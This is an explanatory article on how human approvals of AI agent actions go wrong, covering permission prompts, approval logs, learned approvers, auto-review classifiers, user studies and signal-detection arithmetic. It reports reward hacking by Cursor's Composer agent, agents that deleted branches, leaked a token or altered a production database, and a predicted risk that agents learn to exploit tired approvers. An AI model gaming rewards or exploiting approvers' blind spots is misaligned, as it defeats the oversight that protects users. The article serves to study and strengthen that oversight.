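# Systematic Errors in Human Approvals of AI Actions

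## Approvals, learned approvers and two kinds of error

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) chooses and carries out actions such as editing a file, running a command, sending an email or paying for something. Many agents ask a person's permission before such an action. The software records the answers, and developers can use that record to train a second model that answers in the person's place. This spares people many interruptions, but the second model learns what counts as a good decision from people who were often busy or tired, or who could not see what the action would do. Adding more reviewers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern.

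*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of an agent: a language model, standing instructions that define its job, a memory, and a set of tools through which it acts. An agent asked to book a flight works out that it needs a travel reservation tool and the traveler's name and date of birth, writes a plan, and calls the tool with those details. Because the model picks its steps as it goes, nobody can list them all beforehand, unlike a phone app's permissions, which can be listed when the app is installed. Permission therefore has to be decided while the agent is working. The *approver* is whoever or whatever makes that decision, and is a person unless stated otherwise.

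### The prompt and the record

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, shows a typical permission prompt. The prompt contains the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse.

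The approval prompt does not show what a command will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", so it can be harmless in one project and delete files in another. A person who clicks yes is usually judging a description and the text of the command.

An *approval log* is the stored record of requests and the decision on each. In Claude Code, each entry is a "tool decision" event. Anthropic's monitoring guide lists its fields as the time, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", the source of the decision, and the permission mode in force. The entry includes the command's text only if detailed logging is on. No field records the person's reason or whether the decision was right.

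Anyone training on such a log should check which entries a person actually decided. Closing the prompt without answering is recorded as a reject. Picking "don't ask again" records one accept, and every later matching command in an interactive session adds another, labeled "config", that nobody looked at. In sessions that run without the interactive interface, the later matches carry the same "user" label as the original click, so one decision can look like many.

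### Three uses of the log

The simplest way to reuse an approval is to save it as a standing rule. When a person chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the folder of code under version control). An asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so one click can allow many commands, and may allow more than the person realizes. For example, `devbox run` executes whatever command comes after it, so a rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, where `rm` deletes files. If the original click was a mistake, the rule repeats it on every matching command until somebody removes the rule.

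A *learned approver* is a model that uses past approvals and denials, either as training data or in its prompt, to decide requests that nobody has ruled on. Wu and colleagues built one for data sharing. They asked 205 people which personal details an assistant should pass on in a range of invented situations, then combined a language model that saw some of a person's earlier answers with a method that borrows from people who answered similarly. The combined system matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% when it had no history for the person. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often struggled to give appropriate permissions and granted too much or too little. Because the scores measure agreement with participants' decisions, a system with a perfect score would reproduce those mistakes. A learned approver can also work from general guidelines instead of predicting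 each decision separately. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, mention Hedwig, a system that distills guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input.

Some models that approve actions are not learned approvers in this sense. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier checks each action before it runs, looking for destructive actions such as mass file deletion or leaking sensitive data (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the coding agent's restricted workspace. Both systems look for danger rather than predict what a particular user would click, but a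 developer could use an approval log to tune or score either one, and the log's errors would then affect the tuning or the scores.

The third use is to train the agent itself. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of some numerical reward. The clearest public account concerns a neighboring kind of decision, whether a programmer accepts a suggested piece of code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor turns those decisions into reward. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

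0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.25. The quality of the code enters this sum only through *p*. (The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated, and also depends on the size of the suggestion.) A reward made from permission clicks would have the same property: whatever makes people say yes raises it.

Cursor applies a related method to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports two cases in which the agent exploited the reward. The team at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed and fixed both problems. When human approvals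 are the reward, an agent could exploit the approver's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that if tired people approve whatever reads fluently, training on their approvals can favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This is a prediction from a position paper, but the Composer cases make it plausible.

### What counts as a mistake

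An *acceptable action* is one that the person responsible would allow if they knew its effects and had time to consider it. A *false approval* allows an unacceptable action, and a *false denial* refuses an acceptable one. Anthropic's internal incident log includes actions that few responsible people would accept: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live production database. Approving any of these would be a false approval. Refusing a harmless command because its name looks strange is a false denial, which wastes time and trains a learned approver to refuse such commands too.

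Acceptable actions need a definition that doesn't depend on the approval click, even though clicks are what the log contains. If the click decided what was acceptable, no approver could be wrong, the rate of false approvals would be zero by construction, and a learned approver that copied people perfectly would look perfect. The click is also weak evidence of what the person wants. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A log with so few refusals could come from careful people with a careful agent or from people who had stopped reading the prompts. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a bare "reject" doesn't show whether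 the person is rejecting one action or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish the two.

The definition is hard to apply because logs don't record what someone would decide with full knowledge and enough time. An auditor has to approximate that decision, for instance by running the command in a sealed copy of the system and showing the owner what happened.

It also leaves room for people to differ. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognized airlines. One traveler wants a specialist booking service to have the details, and another never wants anyone to have them. If both are fully informed, approving the same request is right for one and wrong for the other. A decision is a mistake if the person would reverse it given better information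 and more time. Otherwise, it reflects taste or tolerance for risk.

This is why the definition refers to the person responsible, who is not always the person approving the action. A developer with a high tolerance for risk may approve an agent's changes to the production database. If someone else is responsible for that database and would refuse, the approval is false, even if the developer meant it sincerely.

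In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan distinguishes what the task authorizes from what the person prefers. Booking a ride to the airport, for example, was part of the task, but a participant might still want the agent to ask first. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action individually, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight and 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling, both of which were overreach. Many people would still welcome the phone call after thinking it over, so counting all 30 approvals as false would overstate the error. An approval of overreach deserves a close look, but it may not be false.

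### Random and systematic error

Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that an approver passes an unacceptable request with features *x*, such as the type of command, the wording of the description, or how late in the session the prompt appeared. The false approvals are *random error* if *e*(*x*) is the same for every *x*, and *systematic error* if it changes with *x*. The same test applies to false denials, using the probability of refusing an acceptable request. Random errors can be frequent, and more frequent in one direction than the other. For example, someone who passes 20% of all unacceptable requests and refuses 1% of all acceptable ones, whatever their features, is erring at random in both directions. An auditor who checks only a few features can easily miss one that affects the error rate. Error rates may be the same for every type of command but higher in the last hour of the day.

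Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unacceptable. Approvers in two groups each approve 10 of the 50 on average and make no other mistakes. Members of the random group have a 20% chance of approving each unacceptable request. Members of the patterned group always approve the same 10 and reject the other 40. Those 10 are all of one type, such as commands that look like routine cleanup.

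| False approvals | Random group (expected) | Patterned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among the 10 cleanup-like requests | 2 | 10 |
| Among the other 40 unacceptable requests | 8 | 0 |
| Total for one approver | 10 | 10 |
| Total for a majority vote of five | 2.9 | 10 |

The last row assumes five members of a group who decide independently. In the random group the vote goes wrong on an unacceptable request only if at least three of the five slip on it, which has probability

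10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Over 50 requests, that makes about 2.9 false approvals, and nine voters would reduce that to about one. In the patterned group, voting does not change the number of false approvals, whether there are five voters or five hundred, because the same feature misleads each voter even if they don't confer or copy one another.

Both groups have the same overall error rate, 1% of all requests or 20% of the unacceptable ones, so this rate can't distinguish them. Agreement between approvers, a common check on label quality, is misleading here because it makes the patterned group look more reliable. Five members of the patterned group agree on every request, while five members of the random group are unanimous on only about a third of the unacceptable ones. The overall error rate is also an unreliable guide when the agent's behavior changes. If 30 of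 the 50 unacceptable requests are cleanup-like commands, a member of the random group still approves about 10 unacceptable requests, but a member of the patterned group approves 30.

Real approvers probably fall between these extremes. In Yan's study, the share of the 34 participants who approved an overreach action ranged from 20.6% for the public post to 88.2% for the phone call. If participants voted independently with those probabilities, majority voting would reduce mistakes that few people make but increase those that most people make. A majority of five voters would approve the post about 6% of the time and the call about 99% of the time.

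This determines the order of work for anyone building or auditing an approval system. The first step is to learn which errors people are likely to make, because a test can only find a pattern in features that someone thought to vary. The second is to learn how training changes those errors, since a learned approver may average some of them away and reproduce others on requests no person has seen. These two steps establish what to test for, and the tests need requests whose right answers are known independently of human approvals. Correction comes last because the remedy depends on the kind of error. Adding reviewers, for example, helps with random errors but not with systematic ones.

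## What people approve and refuse when AI agents ask

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with its coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

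The testers approved 910 of the commands and refused 143, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that testers refused.

By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch, although this evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

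Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. That pattern would make the error systematic, though some of the drop could come from differences between people. Anthropic does not report whether the organizers randomized where the dangerous commands appeared. If they did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

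Anthropic sells the product that contains this classifier, and it published the experiment to explain why automatic mode was becoming the default. People and the classifier judged the same commands, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It is much less certain that people would approve 86% of dangerous commands in real work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and someone who thinks a machine is disposable has little reason to refuse a destructive command on it. A developer whose own database was at stake would probably read more carefully. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* advised against replacing careful human review with the classifier for critical infrastructure.

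Anthropic published only averages, which is the bigger limitation for someone building a learned approver. The averages don't show which commands the testers missed, so nobody outside the company can check whether the misses were concentrated among commands that look like routine work. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands testers refused, so readers can't tell whether someone who refused the dangerous command recognized it or was refusing many commands.

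### Approval rates in ordinary use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in the earlier post. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic reads the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The plan rejections do show that users are willing to say no. But rejecting a plan often means asking for a better one, and a plan has more parts to object to than a single command, so the two rates would probably differ even if people read both with equal care.

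A 97% approval rate is not itself proof of error, because it depends on how many of the requests deserved approval. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unacceptable, *f* the share of those that people approve, and *d* the share of acceptable requests that people refuse. The approval rate is

*uf* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*).

Many combinations of the three give a 97% approval rate. For example, if people refused 30 of 1,000 prompts, it could be that exactly those 30 requests were unacceptable and nobody made a mistake. But if only 10 were unacceptable and people missed them as often as the testers did, they would have approved about 9 of the 10, and about 29 of the 30 refusals would have been of harmless commands.

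An approver that catches most dangerous requests can still approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approved about 99% of the real requests that reached it and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped in harmful ways. If the reviewer catches a similar share of harmful requests in real use, at most about 1% of the real requests were harmful. Claude Code's prompts may well contain a different mix of harmful and harmless requests, but if the mix were similar, a flawless approver would approve about 99% of them, more than users do now.

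The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as `python` followed by anything, which permits nearly as much because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or of those with a rule, so together they make up either 48% of users or about 24%. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users had the same `python` rule.

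Many people turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. A log of answered prompts will therefore underrepresent experienced and permissive users, and will include few of the commands that people trusted enough to stop checking.

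Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may approve by hand because their work is riskier.

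*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall under both. These reports can't give an error rate, because people rarely report approvals that turned out fine.

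### Approving more than the task required

Yan's study of a simulated day gives a separate approval rate for each action, which the tester experiment does not. Its 113 participants, all US residents, took about 11 minutes on average. Their agent sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finalized travel plans. Seven of its 18 actions were overreach.

Each participant used one of three permission designs. With per-action approval (34 people), the participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. With automatic review (44 people), a model had assessed the actions beforehand and let 8 run, referring the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. With user-written rules (35 people), the participant first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private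 information. Five actions had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that participants approved for each overreach action. The number of prompts in the last column varies from 23 to 31 because only participants with an "ask" rule saw a prompt.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
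| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
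| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Under per-action approval, only the phone call clearly differed from the other actions. Participants approved the other six 32% of the time on average. With only 34 people, the gap between the public post (7 approvals) and the insurance (12) could easily be chance. The same participants refused only about 6% of the actions that the task required.

Automatic review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without making people stricter. Participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. Seven of the ten prompts were for actions that overreached, and participants still approved 46.1% of those actions.

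The user-written rules blocked the fewest overreach actions, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for per-action approval and 53.9% for automatic review. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rules and per-action approval was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and automatic review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

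The rules blocked so few overreach actions because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postpones the decision. Of the 245 overreach actions across the 35 participants, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had explicitly approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran.

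The breadth of the categories explains much of the preference for "ask". Before the simulated day, each participant had judged two examples from every category. In 66 of the 140 cases, their two answers differed, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. A single rule about spending, for example, can't allow necessary fees but forbid extras. In another 52 cases, the participant had answered "ask me first" both times, and all but one of these became "ask" rules too. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants wrote their rules without knowing which actions they would apply to, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private data, even though every private-data action that day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful.

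It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that category, which left a more permissive group answering. But that explains only part of the gap. Including the actions that rules settled automatically, 60% of overreach ran under user-written rules and 40% under per-action approval. Some participants went against their earlier answers. In 56 cases, a prompt matched an example to which the same person had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once the action had a context, or may just have clicked yes. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

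This is a small scripted study by a single author, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan set out the main analyses in advance, which makes the headline comparison more trustworthy than the exploratory findings about why people approved. Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group joined later, when the study was admitting people to that group only, but leaving them out makes the gap from per-action approval slightly larger, at 25 points. The result shows that an interface can cut prompts by 40% and leave participants feeling just as much in control while more overreach gets through. It doesn't show that writing one's own rules makes people careless, because the three designs differ in several ways at once.

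### Which requests get through

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly all said they are more willing to grant read-only access.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this for at least one type of action as the rest (61% against 67%, a gap that could be chance). Those who knew of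 a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more problems, although the difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. The survey measured self-reported inattention rather than mistakes, since approving a harmless command without reading it is still correct.

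Two other 2026 studies recorded decisions on requests with known right answers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of safe ones. Approvals of unsafe requests fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. When the prompt used the same facts to spell out the combined effect, approvals fell to 24.2% for unsafe requests and 85.8% for safe ones. With only 20 people per interface, the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance. A false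 approval in a log may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the person who answered it.

The most detailed figures on particular commands come from a browser game. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. On average, players missed a third of the threats. They missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes the entire disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as one that displays the user's cloud credentials. Displaying a file requires only read access, the kind that practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were most comfortable granting.

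The commands in the table are among the ones players most often got wrong.

| Command | Effect in the game | Players who approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `npm run analyze` | Harmful: sends project data to an outside server | 64.7% |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` | Safe: stops a program that is occupying a network port | 57% |
| `rm -rf dist/` | Safe: deletes build output before a new build | 55% |
| `npm run setup` | Harmful: runs a malicious script | 48.0% |
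| `npm run deploy` | Harmful: runs a malicious script | 44.9% |
| `npm config set registry` (internal address) | Safe: downloads packages from an internal server | 41% |

Refusal rates would be different at work. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than a developer normally meets, and players knew to look for them, which probably made them refuse more of everything. Comparing commands within the game is more informative, since the same conditions applied to all of them. Players refused `npm run analyze` 35% of the time, even though the history just above the prompt showed the script's contents, including the part that sends data out. They refused the harmless `rm -rf dist/` more often, 45% of the time.

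## Why familiar requests pass and unfamiliar ones are refused

The approval log records the same click whether a player in Wauters's game approved `npm run analyze` without reading it or read it and judged that such scripts are almost always harmless. Paying more attention would help players who skipped the text, but it would do little for those who weighed the odds sensibly and were unlucky.

Most of the relevant research is on security warnings and searches for rare objects, such as a weapon in a suitcase. It explains fairly well why people approve familiar requests. There is less evidence on why they refuse unfamiliar but harmless ones, and it is more indirect.

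### Repetition wears down attention

People respond less to something the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it in 15 people who spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different forms, such as with a red background or a zoom animation. Activity in brain regions that process images fell with repetition. Fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), recorded by an eye tracker, fell from an average of 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. An earlier scanner study, which *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarizes,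 found a weaker response as early as the second viewing.

The scanner study recorded no security decisions, so the same researchers ran a three-week field experiment with an Android app store they had built. Every weekday, students downloaded and ranked three apps. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and made them pass a quiz on this list. Among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of such apps fell from 87% to 55%. Each further warning lowered the odds of a refusal by only about 2.7%, but the students saw nearly five warnings a day. Among the 47 whose warnings kept changing appearance, refusals fell from 87% to 76%.

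More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students were not simply learning that danger was rare. They hadn't forgotten the list either, since at the end they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. But the apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one came to no harm and may have learned that the rule didn't matter. That can't be the whole explanation, because a new color or animation kept refusals higher even though it gave no information about consequences.

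*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Busse and colleagues tried to replicate a habituation result but did not reproduce the original data. They had added a payment, made some smaller changes and used a different statistical test. The original result may have been wrong, or people may habituate less when money is at stake.

The evidence on AI agents is only suggestive. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Tiredness or growing trust in the agent could explain both findings.

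### Habituation spreads to requests that look alike

Habituation to a prompt should raise approvals of every request that appears in it. It can favor some requests over others only if it carries over from one request to similar ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested a version of this carryover with 600 online participants, who sorted pictures of Batman into animated and photographic ones. After each picture, a notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue". The notification copied the design of Firefox's request to share the user's location. Some participants saw a security message after the first picture, before any notification, while others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

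The share of participants who clicked through the location request rose from about 25% to about 46% after 14 notifications, which is 2.6 times the odds (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The odds roughly doubled for a request to install a browser extension, which looked somewhat like the notification, but this result was borderline. There was no reliable change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

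Tiredness is an unlikely cause. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and they dismissed it no faster after 14 notifications than at the start. The messages also differed in content, so appearance may not explain the whole pattern. A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), found the same spread in three more experiments, two in the field. It suggests that the spread can happen even when a person can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

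A coding agent may use the same dialog box to ask permission to run tests and to delete files. These experiments suggest that the routine requests make people less careful with the dangerous one. People used to approving `npm test` may also be less careful with a similar command, such as `npm run analyze`, but this is an inference, because the researchers varied how the message looked, not how a command was worded.

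### Rare dangers and the threshold for refusing

People also miss dangers because dangers are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect despite their training, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

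*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons an approver might miss an unacceptable request. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is how well the approver can tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The *threshold*, or criterion, is how strong the signs of danger must be before the approver refuses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one (a standardized difference of 1.80), while sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

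A higher threshold can be the right response to rarity. Let *p* be the share of requests that are unacceptable. Let the *evidence ratio* be the probability of seeing what the approver sees if the request is unacceptable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is acceptable. The odds that the request is unacceptable are then the evidence ratio times *p*/(1 − *p*). Refusing is cheaper on average when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a false approval, exceed the cost of a false denial. The approver should therefore refuse when

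evidence ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false denial)/(cost of a false approval).

Suppose a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false denial. If 5% of requests are harmful, the threshold is 19/100 = 0.19, and the approver should refuse even some requests that look more like safe ones than harmful ones. If 0.1% are harmful, the threshold is 999/100, or about 10, and the approver should approve a request unless its details are about ten times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a safe one.

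To turn these thresholds into error rates, suppose that the approver's impression of a request's danger, *s*, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for acceptable requests and 2 for unacceptable ones. Then *d*′ is 2 and the evidence ratio is e^(2*s* − 2). An approver with a threshold of 0.19 refuses when *s* is above 0.17, and one with a threshold of 10 refuses when *s* is above 2.15. The last row of the table describes a different person, who keeps the lower threshold but approves 54.5% of prompts without reading them.

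| Approver | Refuses unacceptable requests | Refuses acceptable requests | Measured *d*′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive, threshold 0.19 | 96.6% | 43.3% | 2.0 |
| Attentive, threshold 10 | 44.0% | 1.6% | 2.0 |
| Inattentive, threshold 0.19 | 44.0% | 19.7% | 0.7 |

When 0.1% of requests are unacceptable, the attentive approver does best with a threshold of 10, even though this misses more than half of the unacceptable requests. If each false denial counts as 1 penalty point and each false approval as 100, that approver's errors add up to about 72 points per 1,000 requests. Approving everything would add up to 100 points, and keeping the threshold at 0.19 would add up to about 436, nearly all of it from refusing harmless requests.

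The same arithmetic could explain why familiar requests pass and unfamiliar ones are refused. Suppose an approver believes that a familiar type of command is harmful once in 1,000 times and an unfamiliar type once in 20. Applying a threshold of 10 to the familiar type and 0.19 to the unfamiliar one, the approver would refuse 1.6% of the harmless familiar commands and 43.3% of the harmless unfamiliar ones. Beliefs about how often each type causes harm are enough to produce this difference, without any lapse of attention or irrational fear of novelty. The beliefs in this example are invented, and if an approver's real beliefs are wrong, the thresholds will be wrong too. Even with accurate beliefs, any harmful commands the approver lets through are still false approvals.

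Paying closer attention to some prompts doesn't help. Like `npm test`, the command `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, doesn't show what its script does. If the text is equally likely to appear with a harmless script and a harmful one, the evidence ratio is 1. Given the losses above, an approver who sees only the command should approve every such request if fewer than about 1 in 100 are harmful, and refuse every one otherwise.

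How much rarity affects approvals in practice is uncertain. Reading one command is more like classifying an object than searching for one, and approvers seldom learn whether an approval was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in visual search when people learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. They also cite a face-matching study in which rarity increased misses only with such feedback.

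Without feedback, the effect can even reverse. Levari and colleagues, whose work Caruso and colleagues describe, found that as one category of object became rarer, people widened it to include objects they had previously left out. Approvers who did the same would refuse more harmless requests as dangerous ones became rarer. But when an approved command runs without visible trouble, people may take that as confirmation and approve more.

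### Telling a high threshold from inattention

The last two rows of the table have the same miss rate, so telling whether an approver has a high threshold or isn't reading also requires the share of acceptable requests they refuse. Raising the threshold from 0.19 to 10 cuts that share from 43.3% to 1.6%. Clicking yes without reading reduces refusals of acceptable and unacceptable requests by the same proportion, so 19.7% of acceptable requests are still refused. The inattentive approver's measured sensitivity therefore drops to 0.7, even though they judge the requests they read as well as before.

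The calculation converts each refusal rate to a position on the standard bell curve and subtracts one from the other. For the averages from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, *d*′ is about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the prompt that spelled out the combined effect. The second prompt seems to have helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones and made them more willing to refuse, but these figures are rough because each prompt was tested on 20 people. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that people were inattentive, because a prompt that hides a command's effect also lowers sensitivity.

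Visual search researchers can also separate general inattention from the effect of rarity by mixing a rare and a common target in the same session. General inattention should cause misses of both. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants missed the rarer target more often, so inattention can't be the only cause there. If approvers began missing more harmful requests of both common and rare kinds, that would point to inattention.

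People can also stop reading too soon. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* lists ending the search early as a possible cause of rare-target misses, alongside a higher threshold. For a permission prompt, that could mean reading the start of a long command and missing a deletion at the end. The title of one study of moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, states the opposite, but inspecting a command is a different task.

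Obvious dangers are the easiest cases to interpret. The evidence ratio for a command that erases a whole disk is normally far above 10, so an attentive approver who would bear the loss should refuse it even if such commands are very rare. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, which looks like inattention, but they had nothing of their own at risk, and the threshold for refusing rises without limit as the approver's loss from a false approval approaches zero. Stakes do affect misses in the laboratory. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the effect of rarity. The decline over a session is also ambiguous, because someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has grounds to lower their estimate of *p*.

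### Why people refuse harmless requests

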